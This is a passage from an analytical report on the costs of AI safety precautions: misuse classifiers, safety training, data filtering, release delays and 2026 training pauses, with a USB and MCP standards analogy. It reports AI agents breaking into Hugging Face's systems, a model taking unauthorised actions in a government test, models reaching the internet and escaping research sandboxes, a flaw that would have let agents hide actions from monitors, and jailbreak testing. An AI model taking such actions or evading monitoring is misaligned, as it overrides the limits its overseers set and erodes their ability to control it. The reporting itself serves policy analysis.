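The percentage also depends on which model the classifier guards, since the same classifier is a smaller share of the cost of running a more expensive model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a cheaper line of models. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers were close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. He doesn't explain why this figure is higher, but those models may have been smaller or may still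 have used an older classifier design. A cautious reading is that the cost fell from about a quarter to between 1% and 5%.

False refusals fell by about a third when the original and new designs are compared on equal terms. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the original design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. The switch to a probe slightly raised refusals.

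The new system is cheaper but does not seem to be weaker. Testers spent over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. They would have found three or four weaknesses at the original design's rate, and one or two at the rate of the new system's immediate predecessor. These numbers are too small to prove that the probe made the system more robust. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks in the design without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues all work for Anthropic, though British and American government institutes have also tested versions of the system.

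### What stayed expensive

Computing is the easiest cost to measure, and Anthropic has not published the other costs in full. For testing, it paid $95,000 in rewards to people who attacked the prototype and $55,000 to winners of a public demonstration in February 2025, in which one team found a universal jailbreak after every participant had failed for five days. These sums are small for a company of Anthropic's size, but each new design needs another round of testing. Staff probably cost far more. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, and some of the people it credits worked only on building infrastructure or monitoring live traffic.

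The burden on legitimate scientists may not have fallen much either. A refusal rate of 0.05% is one message in 2,000, but the refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that the first version's false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. If 1% of messages concerned the relevant parts of chemistry and biology, and all the false refusals fell on them, the system would refuse 5% of those messages. The average user would never notice the classifier, but a drug company refused that often might well switch to a less careful developer.

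Google's experience suggests that both the saving and its limits are general. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a harder case because defenders ask very similar questions. Uncertain cases, fewer than one in ten, go to a language model. The combination made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its running cost, and Google has put such probes into the public version of Gemini. But probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones, and training on long texts cost more than ten times as much, so the team designed new kinds of probe to avoid that expense. Kramár and colleagues also warn that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to them.

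### Two other precautions with published costs

Training a model to refuse harmful requests takes very little computing, but it can make the model worse at other tasks. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Safety Tax*, using open models trained to reason through problems at length. Their main model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 63.4% on three sets of mathematics and science questions and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of dangerous questions. They then trained it on 1,000 examples of refusals, in two ways.

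Training on examples of long reasoning followed by a refusal cut harmful answers to 30.8% and lowered average accuracy by 7.09 points. When the examples contained almost immediate refusals instead, harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but accuracy dropped by 30.91 points, to below that of the model from which the reasoning model had been built. This second kind of training took ten minutes on eight processors. For a company in a race, losing accuracy matters much more than a 1% computing cost, because customers compare models by their performance.

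Academic researchers ran this experiment with a simple training method, and large developers probably lose less. Another model in the same study lost only 1.01 points on the science questions after the longer training, but its harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews later attempts to reduce the loss by choosing safety examples closer to the model's own way of reasoning, or by leaving the parameters that matter most for reasoning unchanged. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the methods it covers reduce the loss but don't eliminate it.

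Filtering the training data looks much cheaper. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons before training, so that the model never learned what they contain. Like Anthropic's classifiers, their filter starts with a check that takes little computing. It searches every document for suspicious terms and sends only those with at least two, about 8% of the total, to a small classifier. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, over as many as 10,000 steps of further training.

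These models had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems, though the effort of filtering probably would, since each document takes the same work to filter whatever the size of the model trained on it. The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also makes the model less helpful to biologists who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons, because it deliberately removes that knowledge.

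### Who runs classifiers

Three developers have clearly adopted classifiers or similar monitors against biological and chemical misuse, all in 2025, before the cheap version appeared. Anthropic has used them since the middle of that year, when its tests could no longer rule out that its newest model would substantially help an amateur. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. *GPT Agent is standing by* quotes OpenAI as describing "always-on classifiers and reasoning monitors", which it introduced as a precaution without definitive evidence of danger. OpenAI reported that the monitor scored 84% on one set of test questions, and *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, judged the protection moderately robust. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a broadly similar approach for a later OpenAI model, with new protections against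 cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind added safeguards when its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a comparison of four developers, found that DeepMind used classifiers but disclosed almost nothing about how well they worked.

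According to the same comparison, xAI gave even less detail, claiming to have "filters" against biological and chemical weapons without saying what they were. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). The model's training alone could produce that refusal rate, so the figure doesn't show that Meta runs a separate classifier.

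Less is known about the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades nine developers, urged DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, a document that sets out which capabilities trigger which precautions. A company without one may still have a classifier, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

A company can also have a classifier that works poorly. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards varied greatly between companies and between kinds of misuse, and that attackers could still break some quickly and cheaply. Someone blocked by one company can try another, so each careful company protects the public less than its own test results would suggest.

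The price of a classifier hardly matters for developers that release open weights, meaning they publish a model's complete parameters for anyone to download. They can run a classifier on their own website, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without one. Users can also retrain the model, and O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo the existing protections against retraining. A lasting safeguard for an open model has to be built into the model itself, so filtering the training data is the more relevant precaution.

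### Whether price explains adoption

Developers acted against misuse before classifiers became cheaper to run in 2026, which counts against lower costs as the main cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all acted when their own tests suggested that a new model might be dangerous, and Anthropic did so when the best published version of its classifiers still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Developers had also made pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that all its member companies have since published frameworks with commitments to prevent misuse.

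Cost may still have influenced the decision in ways that are hard to see. Cunningham and colleagues mention that OpenAI's 2025 systems already used a fast topic filter to decide which messages needed a more expensive check, so OpenAI may never have faced a cost as high as Anthropic's. Anthropic did not deploy the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. It is also hard to tell whether the cheaper design has led any other companies to adopt classifiers, because outside assessments grade safety policies or test how hard a model is to break, and do not track when each company added a classifier or how much it spent.

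Lower costs are perhaps more likely to affect whether companies keep their classifiers. Amodei praises the other companies that have adopted them, but he says that nothing obliges anyone to continue and fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies switch them off to save money. At an overhead of 1%, they would save little. A classifier also operates mostly after release, so skipping it saves less time than skipping months of testing. In the two-company example, even free precautions did not prevent defection because the defector reached the market sooner, but that advantage is smaller here. As in the models of risk compensation, developers may still put part of the saving into releasing more capable models, since Sharma and colleagues want safeguards so that developers can release models with advanced scientific abilities.

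Recent behaviour loosely fits this account. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous, some because competitors might not do the same. During the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept working on classifiers. One would expect this of companies that respond to cost, because pausing is expensive and classifiers are cheap. But the two precautions differ in much more than cost, and a classifier also protects a company from the scandal of having helped someone build a weapon.

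## Delaying a release: a precaution whose cost depends on rivals

A company that holds back a model for six weeks may spend very little on the wait, but it gives up part of its lead, and it stands to lose more when more competitors are close behind. A misuse classifier, by contrast, costs about the same whether the company has one competitor or ten.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. In 2026, when rivals were close behind, Anthropic and OpenAI paused for only days or weeks.

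### What a delay costs

Some invented numbers show how the cost depends on rivals. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a week and expects its next model to add 10% to that, so each week of delay costs it $0.1 billion in sales. Suppose also that each rival that keeps working has a 5% chance every week of releasing a comparable model first. If that happens, the company loses 5% of its revenue for a year, or $2.6 billion. When it waits T weeks while n rivals keep working, the expected cost in billions of dollars is

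0.1·T + 2.6·(1 − 0.95^(nT)).

The first term is the lost sales. The second is the chance that at least one rival releases first, multiplied by what the company loses if that happens.

| Rivals that keep working | Chance of being overtaken in six weeks | Cost of a three-week delay | Cost of a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 1 | 26% | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
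| 4 | 71% | $1.5 billion | $2.4 billion |

With four rivals, a six-week delay costs the company nearly 5% of its yearly revenue, and three quarters of that cost comes from the risk that a rival overtakes it. A six-month delay would make being overtaken almost certain.

Better engineering helps less with delays than with classifiers. Faster tests can shorten a delay, but with four rivals, halving it from six weeks to three lowers the cost by only about two fifths, because much of the risk comes in the first few weeks. Some delays are also hard to shorten, because a company may need time to watch how a model behaves or to repair an unexpected weakness.

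The 5% figures are guesses, so the true cost could be much higher or lower. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays", but it did not say how much. Even short delays may matter, since six weeks is most of the time a model typically spent at the top of Epoch AI's index.

### Safety frameworks that make allowance for rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge this problem in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to wait if the safeguards are not ready.

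The April 2025 version includes an exception. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of risk. It reasons that the rival's system would already have made the world more dangerous, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce the danger. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had increased. It would also have to announce that it was lowering its requirements, judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

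Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was among the clause's critics (Fortune, 2025). One objection is that a single careless company could lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose that several careful companies, each with such a clause, have safeguards at a level of 10, and a careless rival releases a system with safeguards at 4. Each careful company could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company applies it to itself. Its own drop may look harmless when a more dangerous system is already on the market, even if several such drops together would be harmful.

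The clause reduces a careful company's exposure, because the company does not have to keep taking full precautions while a rival takes none. It might also deter the rival, which gains less from cutting corners if it expects others to follow. But in the simulations by Han and colleagues, developers who retaliated in a short race responded too late, and rigorous confirmation takes time. The clause may not stay in its current form. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level.

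Anthropic went further and dropped a promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained it. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

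Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, gives a fuller reason. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says that Anthropic cannot commit to the second list alone. It still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress:

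- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

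A delay loses the least ground to rivals in these two situations, because either nobody is close enough to overtake or the rivals are spending time on precautions too. The policy includes no such promise for when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a delay loses the most ground. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

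But a rival deciding whether to wait can rely somewhat on a promise to pause and very little on the freedom to pause, so dropping the pledge may have reduced the trust that makes cooperation worthwhile. Anthropic could answer that rivals would not have believed a pledge it had such strong reasons to break. The wording also matters outside the company because, as GovAI notes, safety frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

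### Training pauses in 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their training within months of Anthropic's change. Pausing training delays the release of the model that training would have produced.

OpenAI was the first to pause work. In July, its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In early August, OpenAI also found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra experiments that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

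OpenAI wanted the time to secure its research systems, monitor more of its models' activity and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It estimated that the new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. That is far more than the 1% for Anthropic's newest classifiers, even though both systems start with checks that need little computing.

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that came to light in late July. In one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

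OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and internal use of them. It resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then repaired.

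Outsiders cannot easily tell how much safer a pause has made a company. In October, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

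On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next frontier model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

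Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

### Did the companies give up much?

These pauses can be read as evidence that companies will make substantial sacrifices without being forced to. The forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* quotes an August statement in which Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Both companies also moved staff or computing power away from the work that keeps them competitive, which they are unlikely to have done just for show.

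A less generous reading is that the companies gave up little. OpenAI's pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. Both of them, and Anthropic's first pause, followed embarrassing incidents. A company has selfish reasons to stop after such an incident, because continuing with a known security hole risks another break-in, and possibly lawsuits and lost customers. Existing products stayed on sale. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes the August pause as covering a specific slice of high-risk training and testing, while most research and deployment continued.

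The summer pauses also gave neither OpenAI nor Anthropic much of a lead over the other, because both companies stopped some training within the same few weeks. Nolan suggests that the two had begun competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable rival.

The November delay is the best evidence for the generous reading. It was longer than OpenAI's two pauses combined, and Anthropic did not present it as a response to an incident. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days earlier, so it could afford to wait, although its new shareholders also gave it a reason to hurry. But Anthropic chose the six-week minimum itself, and the smaller-scale research reduces the time actually lost.

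These pauses show that a leading developer will voluntarily give up weeks of progress, especially after a scare. They are much weaker evidence that it would give up six months while a careless rival caught up, the situation that Anthropic's policy leaves open. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

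### Making a delay mutual

In the invented example, a six-week delay costs a company $2.4 billion if its four rivals keep working and $0.6 billion if they all wait too. This difference is the economic argument for a coordinated slowdown. Each company would still lose sales, but none would have to fear that the others were using the time to overtake it.

The employees' petition of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", sought government support for this. Its signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. A pacing rule could therefore apply only to the most advanced systems.

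On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that legislation was too slow and that AI companies should set voluntary standards until it arrived. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company deciding to do so by itself. In effect, they would forbid joint delay, which hurts each company less than delaying alone.

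The case rests on the Sherman Act, an American law against agreements that restrain competition. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' posts as public acceptance. According to the commentary, the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers joint safety tests and shared information about threats lawful. Courts judge such cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. The commentary also reports that Álvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, and Jonathan Kanter, who used to run antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, agree that companies need no exemption to work together on safety.

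A pact to slow innovation is much riskier under antitrust law. Vinson & Elkins thinks the rule of reason would be a fragile defence, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what that law forbids. The court had not ruled by mid-November. If it accepted that public statements can amount to an agreement, a cautious lawyer might even worry about conditional promises like Anthropic's, which explicitly depend on what competitors do.

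Amodei had foreseen some of this in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them, with an antitrust exception limited to discussions of safety. By the end of November he was asking for a federal law, which he called the only way to ensure that everyone complied. UA.News reports that his proposals include a risk assessment before each new round of training, mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and a regulator that can block the release of a model that is too dangerous. A law would also reduce the antitrust problem, since each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

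The US government has so far preferred a voluntary accord, which it signed with leading AI companies on 29 September without offering them antitrust immunity. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither step requires a company to delay a model. Auditors could still make a later agreement to delay easier to keep, because a company is more likely to wait if it can check that its rivals are waiting too.

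Companies that stay outside an agreement also limit how much it lowers the cost of waiting. If three of the four rivals in the example join a six-week delay and one does not, the cost to each careful company falls from $2.4 billion to $1.3 billion, which is still more than twice what it would be if everyone waited. The company that stays out also has six weeks to win their customers without competition from new models. All six companies at the December meeting are American, so the accord places no obligation on Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

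The July petition called for an international effort, which would address this if enough countries took part. AI Futures Project also put international coordination first in an earlier plan, but now suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. A national limit puts American companies at little disadvantage while their foreign rivals are far behind, but at a greater one as the gap closes.

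## USB connectors: a standard that firms follow for their own sake

OpenAI uses the USB connector as an example of a standard that companies gain little by ignoring. The connector standard is self-enforcing, meaning that each firm follows it out of self-interest once enough others do. But the USB specifications also include rules about the electronics behind the plug, and a product can break those rules and still fit every socket.

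### Why a lone firm keeps to the standard plug

A connector becomes more useful as more devices accept it, which economists call a network effect. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro modelled buyers who choose a product partly by how many compatible products they expect other people to own. Such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because if people expect a plug to become the standard, they buy devices that use it. The same market could therefore settle on different plugs, depending on what buyers expected at the start.

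Some invented numbers show when this happens. Suppose a small manufacturer chooses between the standard plug and a new one. The new plug is better in itself by an amount q, and compatibility with every other device on the market would be worth b. If a share x of those devices use the standard plug and the rest use the new one, the manufacturer keeps to the standard when

b·x > q + b·(1 − x), which means x > 1/2 + q/(2b).

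With q = 2 and b = 10, manufacturers do better to keep the standard plug as long as more than 60% of devices use it. If all devices use it, a manufacturer that switches alone gives up 10 to gain 2. If all devices use the new plug, no manufacturer gains by switching back. Both outcomes are stable, so an industry can stay with the standard plug even though every firm would be better off by 2 if they all switched together. The 60% threshold works like the trust threshold in the two-company example. It no longer applies only if q is larger than b, because a manufacturer then gains by adopting the new plug alone.

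In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied how an industry gets stuck like this. If every firm knows that the others would also prefer the new standard, the first can switch, confident that the rest will follow. If the firms are unsure of one another's preferences, they may all wait for another firm to switch first, even though each would be willing to follow.

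USB had to get past this stage too. Intel, Microsoft, Compaq, IBM and others published the first version in January 1996, when personal computers still had separate sockets for keyboards, printers and modems. Accessory makers had little reason to use the new port while few people owned one, and computer buyers had little to plug into it. In 1998 Apple released the iMac, which had USB ports and none of Apple's older sockets, so companies that wanted to sell printers to iMac owners had to make them with USB. The smaller, reversible USB-C connector followed in 2014.

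An industry body, the USB Implementers Forum, publishes the specifications, tests products, and licenses its logos to those that pass. It also assigns each manufacturer an identification number that computers use to recognise its devices. But a factory can make a cable that fits every USB socket without sending it for testing, as long as it leaves off the logo. Buyers may not notice that the logo is missing, and Benson Leung (2019), a Google engineer, doubted that every user would "understand what the hieroglyphs mean".

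### Cables with the wrong resistor

In 2015 and 2016, many USB-C cables on sale broke a rule that their buyers had probably never heard of. A USB-C phone can draw up to 3 amps from a modern charger, while many older computer ports can supply only 0.5. An older port has no way to signal its limit to the phone, so a resistor in the cable has to do it. This resistor (R) runs from the 5-volt supply to a signalling pin, and a second one of 5.1 kΩ, inside the phone, runs from that pin to ground. Together they set the voltage on the pin:

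voltage = 5 × 5.1 / (R + 5.1).

The specification requires an R of 56 kΩ, which gives about 0.4 volts, and the phone then limits itself to what an older charger can provide. Some manufacturers used 10 kΩ, the value meant for a cable or charger that can deliver 3 amps. That raises the voltage to about 1.7 volts, and the phone may try to draw six times the current the port can supply. Android Authority warned that phones could overload older chargers and hubs this way.

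A buyer would have had trouble noticing the wrong resistor. The cable fitted and charged the phone, and with a strong charger it might have done so faster than a correct cable. Any damage was likely to appear in the charger or laptop at the other end, which the owner might well blame instead. The manufacturers had probably not read the specification closely. They can hardly have been trying to save money, because the two resistors cost practically the same. Lowering the payoff from defecting does little to prevent a violation like this, which gained the manufacturers almost nothing.

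Leung found the problem by testing cables he bought on Amazon, and he posted reviews of them. Fortune (2015) reported that many of the cheap ones did not work properly with Google's USB-C laptops and phones. In February 2016, a cable from a company called Surjtech destroyed his testing equipment, including a Chromebook Pixel laptop. This happened because the manufacturer had swapped the power and ground wires, as Leung wrote in a review quoted in HotHardware's *Google's USB-C Crusader Takes One For The Team*. The cable also had the wrong resistor (10 kΩ) and lacked the high-speed wires that its seller advertised, according to Engadget (2016).

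The following month, Amazon banned merchants from selling non-standard USB-C cables and adapters, as Meyer (2016) reported on 30 March in *Amazon Wants To Protect You From Dangerous USB-C Cables*. The ban covers any that do not comply with the Implementers Forum's specifications, according to HotHardware's *Amazon Bans Shoddy USB-C Cables, Validates Google Engineer's Costly Crusade*.

This gave cable makers a reason to care about the resistor whatever other makers did, because losing Amazon's customers is expensive. The resistor was still hard to see, so someone had to test a cable before Amazon could know that it broke the rule. Before the rule, an engineer who wrote reviews had done much of this testing.

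### A fault that users noticed

The Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer released in June 2019, also had a resistor fault, but its owners found out quickly. A USB-C socket has two signalling pins, and a device that draws power needs a separate 5.1 kΩ resistor on each. The Pi's designers connected both pins to a single one. Basic charging cables still worked. Cables built for fast data or high currents contain an identification chip, which puts another resistor, of about 1 kΩ, on the second pin. Because the Pi joined the two pins, the charger detected both resistors in parallel:

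(5.1 × 1) / (5.1 + 1) = 0.836 kΩ.

This value falls within the range for an audio adapter (Hackaday, 2019), so the charger treated the computer as a headphone accessory and supplied no power.

ITPro's *Raspberry Pi 4's USB-C issue confirmed* describes tests by Tyler Ward, who tried three chargers with an Apple MacBook cable. None powered the Pi, though all three worked with simpler cables. Eben Upton, a co-founder of Raspberry Pi, confirmed the fault and expected a later version of the board to fix it. In *How to design a proper USB-C™ power sink*, Leung wrote that he had seen the same mistake dozens of times, in prototypes and in products on sale. He thought Raspberry Pi had tested only the simplest cables, and he advised designers to copy the circuit in the specification exactly.

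Ward published his findings within a week of the board's release, because a computer that does not start is easy to notice. Finding the cable fault took an engineer with measuring equipment. The need for compatibility gives manufacturers a reason to avoid faults that users notice at once, but no reason to include a safety feature that users cannot see.

Even visible faults do a manufacturer less harm when they appear only in some combinations of products. Leung points out that with older USB plugs, a cable that fitted at both ends would work. By August 2019 there were eight kinds of cable with a USB-C plug at each end, and all of them fitted the same sockets. Someone who connects a monitor with the basic cable from a laptop may get a blank screen, because the cable lacks ten of the wires it needs. The specification could not require those wires in every cable, since that would make simple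 charging cables much more expensive. The owner may blame the maker of the monitor, the laptop or the cable, though only one of the three is at fault.

### When a large firm prefers its own plug

Apple used its own Lightning connector on new iPhones from 2012 until 2023. A firm of that size loses less by deviating than a small one does, because its plug still works with all of its own products. If those products make up a share m of the market, the firm loses b·(1 − m) instead of b when it is the only firm to leave the standard. In the invented example, a firm with 30% of the market loses 7 instead of 10. It then gains by deviating if the better design, the licence fees and the customers who stay because their accessories fit nothing else are together worth more than 7. Katz and Shapiro likewise concluded that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, even where it would benefit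 society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

Lightning was reversible two years before USB-C existed, and Apple charged accessory makers for the right to use it. Apple departed from the USB standard at only one end of the cable and kept a USB plug at the other, so an iPhone could charge from ordinary USB chargers and computers. Accessory makers had to adapt to the iPhone because they would have lost too much business by ignoring its owners. Apple also required a chip in licensed plugs, so the phone could warn its owner about an unlicensed cable. This gave Apple more control than the USB Implementers Forum had over quality that buyers could not see.

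The European Union eventually settled the matter by law. Phone makers had agreed in 2009 to share a common charger voluntarily, but Apple met that agreement with an adapter and kept its own socket. Directive (EU) 2022/2380, adopted in November 2022, makes a USB-C charging port compulsory. The European Parliament lists the devices that it has covered since 28 December 2024:

- mobile phones, tablets and e-readers
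- digital cameras and handheld game consoles
- headphones, headsets, earbuds and portable speakers
- keyboards, mice and portable navigation systems.

The EU's USB-C requirement extended to laptops on 28 April 2026, with exceptions for high-performance machines, according to heise's *Notebooks will be required to charge via USB-C*. *Common Charger Directive (CCD)*, a page by the Irish regulator ComReg, says the requirement applies to devices that charge by wire, so devices that charge only wirelessly do not need the port. The directive also harmonises fast charging so that a device charges at the same speed from any compatible charger. The European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024) estimates that consumers will save about €250 million a year on unneeded chargers.

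Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C in September 2023, 15 months before the deadline. The law changed Apple's calculation because market share doesn't help a firm that cannot sell its product. The law is also unusually easy to enforce, since an inspector can identify the wrong port by looking at it, whereas checking resistor values would mean buying samples and testing them.

### The Model Context Protocol

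The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a connector for AI applications, has a similar weakness. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way for these applications to use outside tools and data, and its makers compare it to a USB-C port. The owner of a database or calendar sets up a program called an MCP server, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then connect through it. A shared protocol reduces the software needed to connect 10 applications to 100 tools from as many as 1,000 separate pieces to 110.

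These network effects seem strong. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the ready-made code for using MCP, four times the number at the start of the year. Applications that use MCP cannot use a server that does not follow the protocol's message format, so the server's owner has a strong reason to get the format right.

The first version of MCP had no rules for checking who is sending messages. In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) project added some, based on OAuth, a widely used system in which a user logs in and approves an application's access, and the application receives a token instead of the user's password. But authorization remained "OPTIONAL", and the rules were only a recommendation ("SHOULD") for web-based servers that offered it. A server without any check still works, and may even be easier to connect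 to because nobody has to log in.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, of which 40.55% let anyone use their tools. Another 29% checked callers with fixed keys or tokens, and 30.45% used OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth, though some of those may have used fixed keys. About 70% of the servers in Zhou and colleagues' study lacked OAuth.

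Security companies have published similar results. *Exposing the Unseen* (Goldberg) describes a 2025 scan by Knostic that found 1,862 servers. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* examines servers that organisations had left reachable from the internet. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examines published code rather than live servers.

| Source | What the researchers examined | Result |
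|---|---|---|
| Skverer | Code of more than 5,200 open-source servers | 8.5% used OAuth and 53% relied on long-lived fixed secrets |
| Goldberg | 119 of the 1,862 servers found | All showed their list of tools to anonymous callers |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% had no authentication and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Wiz | Servers exposed to the internet | About 70% showed anonymous callers all their tools, and about 42% returned real data |
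| Padilla | 414 live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth |

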